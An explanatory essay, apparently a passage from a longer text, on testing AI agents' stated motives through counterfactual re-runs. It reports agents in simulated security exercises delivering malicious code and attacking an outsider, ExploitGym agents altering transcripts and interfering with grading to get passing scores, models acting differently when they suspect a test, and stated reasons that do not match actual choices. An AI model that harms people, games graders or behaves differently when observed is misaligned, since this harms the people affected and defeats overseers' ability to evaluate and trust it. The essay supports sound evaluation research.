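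A stated reason is therefore best treated as one more claim to test. Suppose the refund agent writes in every re-run that it chose a document "because the title matches the ticket", but always opens the top result, whatever its title. Reversing the search results would show that the stated reason is false. If the choice does follow the title, the tester can then delete the sentence giving that reason from the history before the agent acts. If the agent still makes the same choice, that would suggest it didn't need the sentence to decide.

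Researchers can also test an agent's reasons for not acting. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and examined why they stopped short of attacking an outsider. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. The two models behaved almost identically, with GPT-5.5 never delivering malicious code and Opus 5 doing so in 1% of runs. But if their stated reasons are true, removing the obstacles should lead GPT-5.5 to attack more often and make little difference to Opus 5.

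### When an agent recognises a test

Re-runs reveal little about an agent's motives if it behaves differently because it suspects a test. They may exaggerate the danger if the agent causes harm because it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody will be hurt, or understate it if the agent holds back because it suspects someone is testing its conduct.

In the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but an agent may also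 notice a test without mentioning it.

This makes it hard to explain why newer models behave better. Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none, but the newer models also suspected far more often that they were being tested for alignment. XenoSpectrum points out that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Anthropic attributes the decline in biased reasoning to updated training and has some evidence for this. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising tests.

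A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the judge found such an effect in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, but that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction of the effect, readers cannot correct the results for it.

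Testers can at least count signs that the agent suspects a test separately in the changed and unchanged re-runs. If 16 assurances that a person is real make an agent suspicious, attacks may fall because of the suspicion rather than the new information. Reversing the refund agent's search results is unlikely to raise suspicion, because nothing about the new order looks staged. Deliberately varying the realism of the setting is more reliable than comparing only the runs in which the agent voiced no suspicion, since those runs may differ in other ways, such as how long the agent reasoned.

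An agent's remark that its surroundings are simulated is not a reason to dismiss its behaviour. Mythos 5 made such a remark about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of its internal traffic from ordinary use.

### Whether to speak of motives at all

The main argument for speaking of motives is that they can help us predict behaviour that we could not predict from a list of past actions. The ExploitGym agents tried to modify the programs they were supposed to attack, alter their transcripts and interfere with the grading. These actions have little in common except that each could have produced a passing score. The actions alone would not have been enough to predict the next attempt, but someone who knew the agents were aiming for a passing score could have expected them to try another route if one was blocked.

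Reasons also affect how people judge an action and what they do about it. A fake account deceives a real maintainer, but not a character in an exercise. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because of misleading information, better information would have fixed the problem, but the re-runs with 16 clarifications suggest that better information would not have been enough.

One objection to explaining an agent's actions by what it "believed" or "wanted" is that these words imply a unified point of view, which a model may not have. When asked directly, Mythos 5 answered that the attack would harm a real person, but when it continued from the same summary, it attacked. It is hard to say whether the answer or the attack shows what it believed. Järviniemi and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no hidden motive, in which the model's alignment training carries over well to direct questions but less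 well to long, difficult tasks. They also put "motivations" in quotation marks and describe them as difficult to analyse.

A reasonable rule is to use the simplest description that fits the counts. "The agent opened the policy because it came first" describes only how the order of the results affects the choice, without assuming a motive. "The agent wanted to close the ticket quickly" implies that the agent will also skip other optional checks, will open more documents if doing so no longer delays the end of the task, and will not become more careful if the search results are reversed. If those predictions fail, the tester should drop the motive and keep the effect of position.
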